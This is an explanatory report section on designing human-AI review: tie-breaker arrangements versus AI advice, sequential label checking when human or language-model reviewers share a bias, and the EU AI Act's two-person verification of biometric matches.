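The design's advantage depended on the AI usually being right, and on average it was right 77% of the time. The table shows what happened when a person's own answer differed from the AI's.

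| | Share of all cases | Tie-breaker chose correctly | Person with AI advice chose correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right, first human wrong | 21% | 71% | 34% |
| AI wrong, first human right | 13% | 47% | 80% |

People who saw the AI's advice tended to stick with their own answers, which made them miss many of its good suggestions but protected them from its bad ones. Tie-breakers accepted the AI's good answers more often, but when the AI was wrong, they rejected its answer only 47% of the time. Overall, when the AI was wrong, the tie-breaker design was 11.9 points less accurate than people with AI advice and 17.2 points less accurate than people working alone.

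The tie-breakers rejected slightly fewer of the wrong answers than a coin toss would have. They worked without AI advice, so they can't have been deferring to it. More likely, many of the cases that misled the AI were also hard for people. The first human and the AI also seem to have both been wrong on about 10% of all cases, compared with the 7% or so expected if their errors were independent. These shared mistakes never reach a tie-breaker, as is also true of arbitration between two readers.

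Based on the averages in the table, the tie-breaker design was right in about 77% of cases, compared with about 73% for people with AI advice and 69% for people working alone. But the AI alone was also right in 77% of cases, so adding two humans to it did little on average to improve accuracy. An organisation may still want a person to be accountable for each decision.

The tie-breaker design works particularly badly when the humans are much weaker than the AI. People judging hotel reviews were right 51% of the time, and the AI was right 87%. The design would then be right only about 70% of the time, by the paper's formula for independent errors.

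The tie-breaker's accuracy makes a large difference. In the five datasets that allowed the comparison, when the tie-breaker was one of the more accurate people, the design beat AI advice by 5.6 to 17 points, depending on how accurate the first person was. When the tie-breaker was one of the least accurate, the design did 1 to 3.3 points worse than AI advice. Berger and colleagues suggest saving senior experts for breaking ties, since they would then read only the disputed cases.

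These groups were hypothetical. Real tie-breakers would know that the case was disputed, which might make them more careful. If they also learned which answer came from the AI, they could defer to it or dismiss it, and their vote would no longer be independent.

An organisation can also adjust the AI according to how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose the humans and the AI each miss 20% of flawed cases and wrongly flag 10% of sound ones, independently. The tie-breaker design then misses 10.4% and wrongly flags 2.8%. If a more sensitive setting makes the AI miss only 5% but wrongly flag 30%, the design misses 5.6% and wrongly flags 6.4%. If the AI flagged everything, a case would pass only if both humans passed it, so the design would become a two-layer human review. The best setting, like the best number of approvals to require, also depends on how the errors are correlated.

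### When more agreement stops being evidence

An organisation can decide after each review whether to get another, instead of fixing the number in advance. In *JABER*, Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026) propose a method for doing this when reviewers may share a bias. They designed it to check the labels that people and language models attach to data for training or testing AI. For example, a label might record which of two answers is better, and several reviewers might all favour the longer answer.

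The method tracks two unknowns together: whether the current label is right and whether a shared bias is affecting the reviews. After each result, it uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each combination. It then compares the expected loss from accepting the label, asking another reviewer to check it, getting a fresh label, sending the case to a more reliable arbitrator, and leaving it unresolved.

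Suppose a label has a 70% chance of being right before review, and there is a 20% chance that the reviewers share a bias in its favour. Without the bias, reviewers support a right label 80% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. With the bias, they support a wrong label 80% of the time. Suppose also that the label is wrong, the bias is present, and 16 of 20 reviewers support the label.

Someone who assumed the reviews were independent would multiply the odds that the label is right by 4 for each supporter and divide them by 4 for each opponent, reaching about 39 million to 1. But a wrong label with the bias produces the same 80% support as a right label without it, so the 20 reviews can rule out other explanations but can't distinguish between these two. The probability that the label is right therefore levels off at about 90%. More reviews of the same kind won't change it, but a different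 kind of check that the bias affects less could.

In simulations, tracking the two unknowns together reduced the expected cost by 4.65% on average compared with tracking them separately. Yang and colleagues also ran a small test in which language models reviewed 40 factual claims, eight of which had deliberately been given a wrong initial label. The reviewers of each claim saw the same background text, which could be misleading. In one case, the text gave the wrong publication date for *The Hobbit*, and two reviews in a row supported the wrong label. The method still sent the claim to an arbitrator, which looked up the evidence without seeing the background text and judged the claim correctly.

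The method made no errors on the 40 claims, and a version that ignored shared bias made one, a difference too small to show much. Only eight labels were wrong, so even a perfect score is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 30% on such cases. A fixed sequence of checks, chosen in advance using the same model of bias, gave identical results at the same cost.

The method also depends on good estimates of how reliable the reviewers are and how strongly a bias affects them. In another test, it left every case unresolved because its estimate of the accuracy of fresh labels was 73%, when the true figure was 80%. An organisation would have to get these estimates from measurements like those described above.

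A simple check from the same paper may be more useful. Yang and colleagues took a set of deliberately difficult comparisons and measured how often further reviews by language models supported the initial label. The reviews supported right labels 68.8% of the time and wrong ones 68.5%. A supporting review was therefore almost no evidence that a label was right, and more reviews only added to the cost. An organisation can run the same check on its own reviewers with a few hundred cases whose answers it knows.

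### Two people verifying one biometric match

Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act already requires a double check for remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that picks out a face in a crowd. Recital 17 defines these systems as ones that identify people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing them with a database. The European Commission's examples exclude unlocking a phone with your face.

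Users of such a system may not act on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. Law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum are exempt where EU or national law treats the requirement as disproportionate, even though a wrong match in these fields could lead to an arrest or a refused entry.

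The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text as of 27 July 2026 and marks no changes to this article from that year's amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The requirements for this category of high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

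The Act's explanatory preamble makes the requirement to verify "separately" easy to meet. According to *Recital 73*, the two people can belong to the same organisation, one of them can be the system's operator, and automatic logging of their verifications could be enough. Neither the recital nor the article requires that the second person be unaware of the first one's conclusion. The second person could therefore confirm a match already knowing that the first had confirmed it.

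The two verifiers both start from the match the system proposed, even if neither sees the other's answer. The system picks out people who look alike, so its wrong matches tend to be convincing, as the fingerprint match to Brandon Mayfield was. Suppose it wrongly identifies 100 people and each verifier alone would confirm 20 of those matches. If the verifiers' errors were independent, both would confirm four. With an error correlation of 0.5, both would confirm 12, so the second verifier would stop eight of the first's 20 mistakes rather than 16 of them. Neither verifier can correct the system's failure to pick out a wanted person.

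Operators could make the two checks more independent than the law requires. Each verifier could compare the camera image with several similar faces from the database, without knowing which one the system had selected, its confidence score, or the other verifier's decision. This would remove the suggestion that the system had already found the right person, but it wouldn't help much if the wrong person looked most like the image.

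Article 14 also requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to remain aware of automation bias. Awareness may not be enough, since in Skitka's experiments teaching students about the errors this bias causes only partly reduced them. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) warns that checklists, such as confirming that staff have had training, would be a simple way to show compliance but might not reduce the risks the Act is meant to address. A log showing that two people confirmed a match has the same weakness. Planting wrong matches in the system's output would show how many of them both people confirm.
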